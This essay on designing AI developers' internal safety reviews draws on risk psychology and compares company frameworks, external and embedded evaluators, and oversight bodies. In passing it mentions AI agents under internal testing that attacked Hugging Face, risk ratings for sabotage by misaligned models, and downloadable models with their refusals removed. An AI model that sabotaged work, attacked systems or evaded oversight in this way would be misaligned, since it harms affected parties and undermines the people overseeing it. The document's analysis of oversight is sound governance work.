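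In the invented case, a yearly chance of failure of 1 in 1,000 becomes a 3 percent chance over 30 years. For five such developers, the chance of at least one failure in that period is about 14 percent. These figures may get the attention of people who treat 1 in 1,000 as zero, but they would push someone who already overspends on protection to spend even more. The experiments cannot show that people made better choices, because protection cost exactly as much as the average loss it prevented. A developer should use the longer period to draw attention to a risk and the marginal rule to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

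### Near misses that look like successes

A *near miss*, an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not, should usually make people more worried. Suppose that in the invented case luck prevents nine out of every ten potential catastrophes, whatever their underlying rate. The developer should then expect a near miss in about 9 years out of 10,000 if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and in about 9 years out of 100 if the chance is 1 in 100. A single near miss is a hundred times more likely at the higher risk, so a developer that had put the odds at ten to one in favour of the lower figure should now put them at ten to one in favour of the higher one. This raises its best budget from about $32 million to $76 million.

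People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to evaluate a manager whose decisions on a space mission had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss lowers the risk people feel, as distinct from the risk they calculate. People can therefore accept the same statistical estimate as before and still take more risk, because they feel safer.

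How people interpret a near miss can affect how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards including hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. For example, a storm that drops a tree beside a house makes the damage easier to imagine than one that misses by a kilometre, even though the house is left standing in both cases.

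One remedy is to require every incident report to describe the smallest change that would have turned the event into a disaster. A report that closes a case because "no harm occurred" is a warning sign. If someone left a test environment connected to the internet and the model did little damage, a reviewer should ask what a more capable model would have done with the same connection.

Leaders can also help staff notice near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research at NASA in which people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to other goals, such as efficiency, and when the project seemed more significant. The study, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, measured recognition, which is only the first step towards fewer accidents.

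According to Georgetown University's account of research on airlines, regular success breeds complacency because managers turn existing practices into routines and look less hard for improvements. The researchers advised airlines to report more kinds of near miss and to watch for events they once considered unacceptable but now treat as normal because they see them so often.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

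The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings meant to seal it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and withdrew the recommendation.

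In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued that the people working on the shuttle's boosters had, over several years, come to see damage to the seals as normal. She called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals at all. When it did so on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers investigated, concluded that the seal had enough margin, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. More flights returned with damaged seals, and each safe return seemed to confirm that judgement. By Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives under pressure to keep to the schedule.

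No single decision looked reckless. Each time, the people deciding compared the latest damage with damage that engineers had already accepted, and never with the original expectation of none. Senior managers saw only short summaries of the problem, a difficulty Vaughan called *structural secrecy*. On the evening before the launch, the engineers found that they had to prove it was unsafe, although normally they would have had to prove it was safe.

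The shuttle's record of successful flights was weak evidence of its safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79 percent chance that the 24 flights before the accident would all succeed, so the record did not show that they were wrong. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

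Better evidence was available before the Challenger launch, but nobody put it together in time. The discussion on the eve of the launch concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. It found that gas had damaged seals on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

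Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power, in which managers overruled engineers who had warned them. If Vaughan is right, punishing people for breaking rules would achieve little, because they broke few. Perrow's explanation implies that engineers would need the power to stop the launch, and that reminding everyone of the original standard would not help without it. Both explanations can be partly true, since engineers had accepted the damage on earlier flights and managers did overrule them on the evening before the launch.

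A single disaster also cannot show how often normalisation leads to one. Every complex machine has faults that its designers did not expect, and engineers are sometimes right to accept them. Investigators of the second shuttle loss, Columbia in 2003, found that NASA had similarly come to accept insulating foam striking the shuttle on earlier flights. This second case makes the pattern more credible, but it comes from the same organisation. It also shows that the reforms after Challenger did not fix the problem.

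A reviewer should look for an exception that staff keep renewing or a limit they raise each time a result exceeds it. The remedy that follows from Vaughan's account is to keep the original limit in writing and compare every new result with both that limit and the previous result. There is no good test of whether this prevents accidents.

### Tests repeated until they pass

*Motivated reasoning* is the tendency to examine evidence more critically when it points to an unwelcome conclusion. Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated it in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) with a fake medical test. Students put saliva on a strip of paper that never changed colour. Those who believed this meant they might become ill waited longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who believed it meant they were healthy.

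A developer faces the same temptation when a bad result would delay a launch. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If staff accept any pass but repeat a failed test up to twice, and the repeats are independent, the chance of clearing the dangerous model rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. This can happen without anyone lying, because a failed test often has a technical fault, and staff who look for one will sometimes find it. But they don't look as hard for faults in the tests that the model passed.

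The pressure can affect how organisations define a result as well as how they measure it. Karnofsky's complaint about Anthropic's old policy is a first-hand account of that pressure at an AI company.

A reviewer can detect this bias by asking for every run of a test, including abandoned ones, and checking whether repeats mostly follow bad results. Developers can guard against it by writing down the number of runs, the pass mark and the acceptable reasons for a repeat before testing begins. The best evidence for this remedy comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the American government's heart institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did.

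Other changes in medicine could explain part of this drop, such as treatments that already worked well being harder to improve on. The drop is still large, and it supports Koessler and colleagues' argument for stating an acceptable risk before anyone has seen the estimate. Limits set in advance can also make a developer stop too late. If a test turns out to measure the wrong thing, a rigid pass mark could hold back a safe model for months. Staff should be able to change the rule, provided they record the reason and apply the new rule to earlier passes and the latest failure.

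### Imagining the failure in advance

A team that has spent months on a plan tends to be too confident in it, and members with doubts may hesitate to criticise their colleagues' work. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the *pre-mortem* to deal with both problems. Before the team approves a plan, its leader makes finding faults part of everyone's job by asking them to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then the team collects them.

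Some of the support for pre-mortems comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people produced more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. The study counted the reasons but did not test whether they were correct, so it does not show that pre-mortems make people 30 percent better at identifying causes of failure, although advocates often cite it as proof of this.

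Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested this more directly by having 178 people evaluate a university's plan for an influenza epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps if the team was overconfident, but the experiment could not show whether the new confidence was accurate. Pre-mortems also identify possible causes of failure but not how likely each one is, so a team that protected itself against every cause could easily overspend.

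Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a group at Harvard's Belfer Center had carried out a pre-mortem on a hypothetical major terrorist attack that used AI. The group concluded that such an attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded model on its developer's servers or a model that anyone can download. Casper said people had already uploaded some 15,000 downloadable models with their refusals removed. Such an exercise is useful to a developer when it reveals a pathway missing from the developer's own scenarios, which analysts can then add to their estimate.

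A reviewer can tell that a team needs a pre-mortem when its assessment lists many reasons why the safeguards will work and few ways in which they might all fail. A pre-mortem costs so little that it is worth trying even with modest evidence that it helps. In the invented case, it would take 20 people an afternoon and cost perhaps $20,000. It would pay for itself if it led to a change that cost nothing to make and cut the remaining expected loss of $20 million by a thousandth.

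### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

Few studies have looked directly at how staff at AI companies judge rare, severe risks. Most of the experiments used students or online volunteers and small sums of money, and many of the probabilities were much higher than 1 in 1,000. The rarest event in Hertwig and colleagues' gambles had a 2.5 percent chance, and neither McClelland and colleagues nor Chaudhry and colleagues tested probabilities below 1 percent. The exact figure of $264 million from Prelec's formula therefore deserves little trust.

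Expertise does little to prevent these errors. Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *MORSHED*, had 145 students divide 24 units of defence among the links of a small computer network. In one network, every attack had to pass through a single link, but only 27 percent of the students allocated their defences correctly. In another, only 29 percent put no units on a link that was never worth defending. The others spread their defences too widely, and ten rounds of feedback improved their choices only slightly.

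Abdallah and colleagues argue that the results apply to security experts, citing a review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals. Nine of the studies found no evidence of a difference in behaviour, and only one found that the professionals behaved more as theory recommends. Abdallah and colleagues also cite research in which cybersecurity professionals misjudged probabilities as much as the general public. Dillon and Tinsley's research included NASA staff, who were also close to real decisions about safety.

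AI companies differ from these settings in ways that could make the biases weaker or stronger. They can calculate a budget explicitly, which removes probability weighting from that step, but the people who supply the estimates and approve the result are still subject to it. They also release models often, and each release without a disaster adds to the experience that leads people to underweight rare events. Each month of delay costs enough to give staff a reason to doubt bad news. But some people join these companies because they fear a catastrophe, and they may overweight it. The split that McClelland and colleagues found could therefore appear between a company's safety staff and its product managers, each regarding the other as biased.

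Competitive pressure, a record without failures and expensive delays push organisations to stop adding protection too early. Overspending on a frightening but very unlikely failure is more plausible just after an incident, or when someone offers to eliminate a risk completely. A reviewer who looks only for complacency will miss this overspending, and the money could have reduced a more serious risk.

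## Designing the internal safety review

In an internal safety review, a developer checks a risk estimate, decides whether its protection is enough, and records why. The people who know a model best are often the ones who most want to release it, so a good procedure has different people write, criticise and approve the safety case. The developer must also decide what triggers a review, who can stop or appeal a decision, what to publish, and what reopens the review.

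### What triggers a review

A company can hold safety reviews at fixed intervals or in response to events such as a new model. Staff cannot avoid a scheduled review by arguing that nothing has changed, but it may come months after the decision it should have informed. A review tied to a new model comes at the right time but gives staff a reason to call the model a minor update to avoid the review.

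Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

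The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. Staff could therefore use a risky model internally for some time before outsiders read any analysis of it. In the next risk report, Anthropic must review whether such decisions still seem reasonable. The company can learn from this review, but not in time to prevent harm the model has already done.

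OpenAI and Google DeepMind base the decision to start a review more on a model's abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a review begins when a model may have reached a High or Critical level. Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations, which should raise an alert before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025, it extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels in AI research.

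Reviewing too often can make reviews less thorough. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment every three months, but changed the interval to six months in 2024 after finding that teams were putting frequency ahead of thoroughness. Anthropic (2026) also admits that it finished one round three days late and left some basic techniques out of its tests.

### Who writes the case

Anthropic has its own experts write the report. Outsiders would be more independent but would know less about how the model was trained and where its safeguards are weak.

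Many industries require a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. In the invented example, the main claim might be that the yearly chance of failure is no higher than 1 in 5,000. The smaller claims would be that the chance without protection is about 1 in 1,000, that the protection prevents four failures in five, and that monitoring would reveal a change in either.

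*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four ways an AI developer can argue that a model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level.

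A safety case makes it easier for a critic to find a missing step in the argument. Its known weakness is that its writers, who set out to show that the system is safe, tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they left more than 40 percent of the hazards they listed unresolved. An independent adviser had failed to check the work properly.

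In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson noted that few people had studied whether safety cases make systems safer. She proposed that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe instead of trying to show that it is safe. Anthropic's policy goes some way towards this by committing the company to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. A stricter rule would require a separate team with the same access to evidence to write that case by a deadline before the decision.

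### Who attacks it

Colleagues at Anthropic criticise the draft report, and the company usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The authors may revise the report in response. They must also send the internal criticism to the decision-makers, who pass it on to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so an objection can reach both bodies even if the authors reject it.

A company should choose critics who already doubt the plan rather than rotate the role among its supporters. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more original ideas when a member really disagreed than when someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The experiment used small groups and did not involve safety decisions, but choosing critics this way takes little effort.

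Large companies often divide risk management into *three lines of defence*, a model that Jonas Schuett (2022) applies to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work. Specialist risk and compliance staff advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board without going through senior management.

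In the hypothetical case, engineers would run the protections, which cost $32.2 million, and risk staff would question the 1 in 1,000 estimate. Auditors would check whether the company had spent the money and whether all the test results, including the bad ones, had reached the decision-makers. They would not repeat the tests.

In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that auditors can find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also cautions that auditing is expensive, slows work down and depends on having people able and willing to find faults, and that there is little evidence of how well it works. Matthew Ege (2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with more competent and objective internal auditors, but this may be because well-run companies hire better auditors.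 Many banks had all three lines of defense, including internal audit, before the 2008 financial crisis.

Anthropic's policy requires regular internal reviews of how the company carries out the policy, but not an audit team that reports to the board. About once a year, an outside firm must also check whether the company followed the main procedures. The firm does not judge whether the risks were acceptable, so it could confirm that the chief executive received a risk report on time without noticing that the report was wrong.

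### Who decides

A single executive can decide quickly and can't pass the blame to a committee, but may also have a large financial interest in the decision. A board is further from daily commercial pressure, but it depends on summaries written by the people it is supposed to supervise.

Anthropic leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but its policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve any decision that relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, and they learn of other decisions afterwards.

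The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so judges whether that argument played a "major role". But the officer is also one of the two people whose decision might need the Trust's approval, and can therefore decide that it doesn't. The same officer approves development and release decisions and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. A simple fix would be to let the Trust decide when its approval is necessary.

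OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees appointed by the company's leadership, reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may reject the group's advice or act without waiting for it.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
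|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | Internal experts, in a risk report | Staff, in reports on abilities and safeguards | Staff, in a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Role of a higher body | The board and the Trust receive every report and must approve some | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them | None specified |

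OpenAI gives its board the clearest power to reverse a decision, and Anthropic routinely gives its higher bodies the most information. Google DeepMind's framework gives the least detail about who decides, though an earlier version named the company's AGI Safety Council as one body that might decide.

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome of a safety review depends on whether people have to prove that something is safe or that it is unsafe. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. The US Navy began requiring proof of safety after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Its SUBSAFE programme requires documented evidence that each critical part meets the standard, and project managers cannot waive the requirements on their own. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. In the following four decades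 it lost one, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also improved in other ways, so the programme may not explain the whole decline.

The burden of proof can also be too heavy. In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. When regulators applied the same test to about 3,400 products already on sale, they found about 1,050 ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) calculated that the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and that patients lost more from having fewer new treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

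Who should bear the burden of proof depends on what a delay might prevent. Delaying a release by a month costs $136 million by the earlier estimate, which is worth paying if the extra work has a better than 1 in 735 chance of preventing the $100 billion failure. The people who want to release the model should have to prove their case if staff cannot rule out a chance that high. If everyone agrees that the chance is far lower, the people asking for the delay should have to explain what they expect to find.

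### Stopping or appealing a decision

Who can stop work should depend on how much time and money a false alarm would waste. Halting one experiment for an afternoon wastes very little, so any engineer should be able to do it. A month's delay costs about $4.5 million a day, which is a reason to reserve that decision for a few named people. At least one of them should have no bonus or promotion that depends on the release.

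Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. To use this power, the committee has to learn about a problem in time, and employees are often the first to know.

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or by name. They must have a choice of at least two recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company must investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In February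 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something breaks the rules.

This channel covers breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks that the chief executive followed every step and still made a dangerous decision cannot use it to appeal formally. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee with this kind of objection can file a *differing professional opinion*, which a panel of people who were not involved in the decision then examines. The employee can suggest candidates for the panel. A senior manager gives a written answer, which the employee can appeal. A developer could copy this procedure with little effort and set a one-week deadline when a release is imminent.

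California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees who assess catastrophic risks. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its directors. Research on ordinary companies suggests managers should not treat a large number of reports as a bad sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal reporting at American public companies and found that those with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This is a correlation, and employees may report more at companies that already listen.

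People will not use a channel if they think doing so could end their careers. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outside safety researchers. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage other staff from talking to outsiders.

### What the company publishes

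A developer that publishes only its conclusion asks readers to take it on trust, but a full report could help attackers and competitors. Anthropic publishes a redacted version. It may remove passages for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to explain it briefly.

At least 200 employees receive the complete report. Until July 2026 all regular staff received it, but the company decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The change makes leaks less likely, but it also means fewer people could notice if the public version is misleading.

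Now that Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met, its next report should need a full external review if the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions for themselves. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have a relative, partner or housemate there.

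External reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic would like to move the external review ahead of the board's, which would make it easier for the board to act on criticism. Moving it ahead of the executives' decision would be better still, though it could cause a delay of up to a month.

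Earlier reviews show how the work is done. For Anthropic's first report on sabotage, METR (2025) read internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and the company's report and METR's review both changed several times as a result. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers of a later report saw five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

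Correcting a report in private makes it more accurate but hides the company's original mistakes from outsiders. METR dealt with this by publishing both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences. A company could do the same with its own report.

### Evaluators inside the company

Since autumn 2026 the leading developers have also let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its promises. An external reviewer who reads a finished report can do much less of this.

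Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often have too little model access, information and time, and that any of these shortages can make their conclusions less reliable. The agreements differ in how much of each they give evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
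| People and time | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in December |
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model architecture | OpenAI approves which employees they may talk to | OpenAI approves the evaluators and any further access |
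| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

METR has the strongest position. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic employees can share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because METR also works with other developers, but may share details when they really matter. METR staff on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

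CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Only METR has the highest level. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

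OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the November agreements fall well short of it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

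Apollo is also not allowed to publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report but gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

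The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so unpublished results could still change a decision.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The other assessor, Goodfire, examines what happens inside models and works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. This work resembles internal auditing, and an evaluator could do it without access to a model's weights.

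Time limits what any reviewer can find. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which had worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Evaluators who see more secrets can also leak more. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Employees are less likely to volunteer bad news when they know a colleague is watching. Barring evaluators from working at two developers protects secrets without that drawback, but few people are qualified to do the work. The principles in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what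 safety assessors should test* (2026) include giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, provided the period has a fixed end.

Payment also threatens independence. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free use of their models.

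An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Anthropic's concession. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these factories with others whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model is misaligned.

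Even an independent evaluator cannot stop a release under any of these agreements. METR can make a bad decision embarrassing for Anthropic, which may be enough to deter one while the company cares about its reputation. An evaluator would have more influence if the company promised to answer each serious objection in writing before release.

### What reopens a decision

A company can give each approval an expiry date or reopen it when something important changes. An expiry date catches slow changes that nobody reports. Anthropic's cycle of three to six months does this too, and each risk report must cover noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in the previous one. But the policy gives few numerical triggers, so someone could argue that a particular change is not important enough to reopen an approval.

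For the invented case, the size of a change that justifies another review can be calculated. The developer spends $32.2 million on the assumption that the starting chance is 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is *r* times as high, keeping the same budget costs more than the best budget would by

$20 million × (*r* − 1 − ln *r*) a year

as long as *r* is above one-fifth, so that some protection is still worth buying. If the chance has doubled, the mistake costs about $6.1 million a year. If it has risen by a quarter, the cost is only about $0.5 million. Suppose a new review takes $2 million of staff time. It pays for itself within a year if the estimate rises by about half or falls by nearly 40 percent. Smaller changes can wait for the next scheduled review.

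The developer should normally keep the model in use while it reviews a decision again, and suspend the model only if the new evidence suggests an immediate danger. If every new review halted the model for a month, the cost would be $138 million instead of $2 million, and staff would have a strong reason not to report changes that would trigger a review.

### A completed review for the invented case

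The template below fits on one page, and a developer would attach the scenario analysis, the full list of test runs and the written objections. The fictional company has chosen to be risk-neutral, to count all harm no matter who bears it, and to set no separate maximum.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the decision? | Whether to spend $32.2 million a year on protection against this failure |
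| What triggered the review? | The yearly deadline |
| How large is the risk without protection? | A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, or $100 million a year on average. The chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. |
| What does the protection achieve? | It cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000, or to about 1 in 4,800 after allowing for a 1 percent chance that it does not work at all. |
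| Why stop there? | The next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. |
| Which other standards would this fail? | A limit of 1 in 10,000, which would require $46 million a year |
| What is the best objection? | The risk team's critic thinks 1 in 100 is as likely as 1 in 10,000. On that view, the best budget is about $65 million. |
| What is the reply? | The authors put the odds at ten to one in favour of 1 in 10,000. They accept that the evidence is weak and will commission better tests, since knowing the answer would be worth about $34 million a year. |
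| Who decided? | The chief executive and the head of safety, either of whom could have refused. The board received the objection in full. |
| Who can appeal? | Any employee, to a panel that took no part in the decision, with an answer within a week |
| What will be published? | Everything on this page. The attachments will omit details that would help an attacker. |
| What reopens the decision? | Any near miss; an estimated starting chance above 1 in 660 or below 1 in 1,600; a safeguard that fails a test; a significantly more capable model; or the passing of 12 months |

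## What the reviews found and what the companies then did

Real risk reports are much longer than the one-page template and contain fewer probabilities. Anthropic published its first report under the current policy in February 2026. It is more than 100 pages long and rates four dangers in words.

| Danger | Rating in February | What had changed by August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic raised the rating to low |
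| Automated research | Very low | Anthropic saw progress speeding up, but by less than a factor of two |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic corrected the February rating to low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Anthropic narrowed its threshold |

The report's summary gives no probabilities. The section on sabotage comes closest by prioritizing sabotage that could make another global catastrophe at least 50 percent more likely. Readers can use this to compare sabotage with the other dangers, but they can't calculate the absolute increase in risk without the original probability of the catastrophe.

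Anthropic concluded that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test". It argued that continuing lets it do useful things, such as favouring especially beneficial uses of AI, showing that safer practices are workable, and informing the world about the technology. It devotes about four pages to these benefits and less than one to weighing them against the risks.

Even if the verdict is right, it does not show that Anthropic had enough protection. Suppose the product in the invented case is worth $150 million a year to society. It passes a cost-benefit test even with no protection, because the expected loss is $100 million. But spending $32.2 million on protection would raise the net benefit from $50 million to about $98 million.

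### Sixteen answers to one question

Anthropic's rating for automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer distinguish between the models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how the company used the survey.

The most important question was whether the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 people would have chosen that answer if they had each thought the chance was 40 percent, so the survey could not support a rating of "very low", however many people took it.

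Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said this. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the unwelcome answers biases the result, just as repeating only the failed tests does.

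The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Staff read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and a heading over the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

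METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which no one credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 percent.

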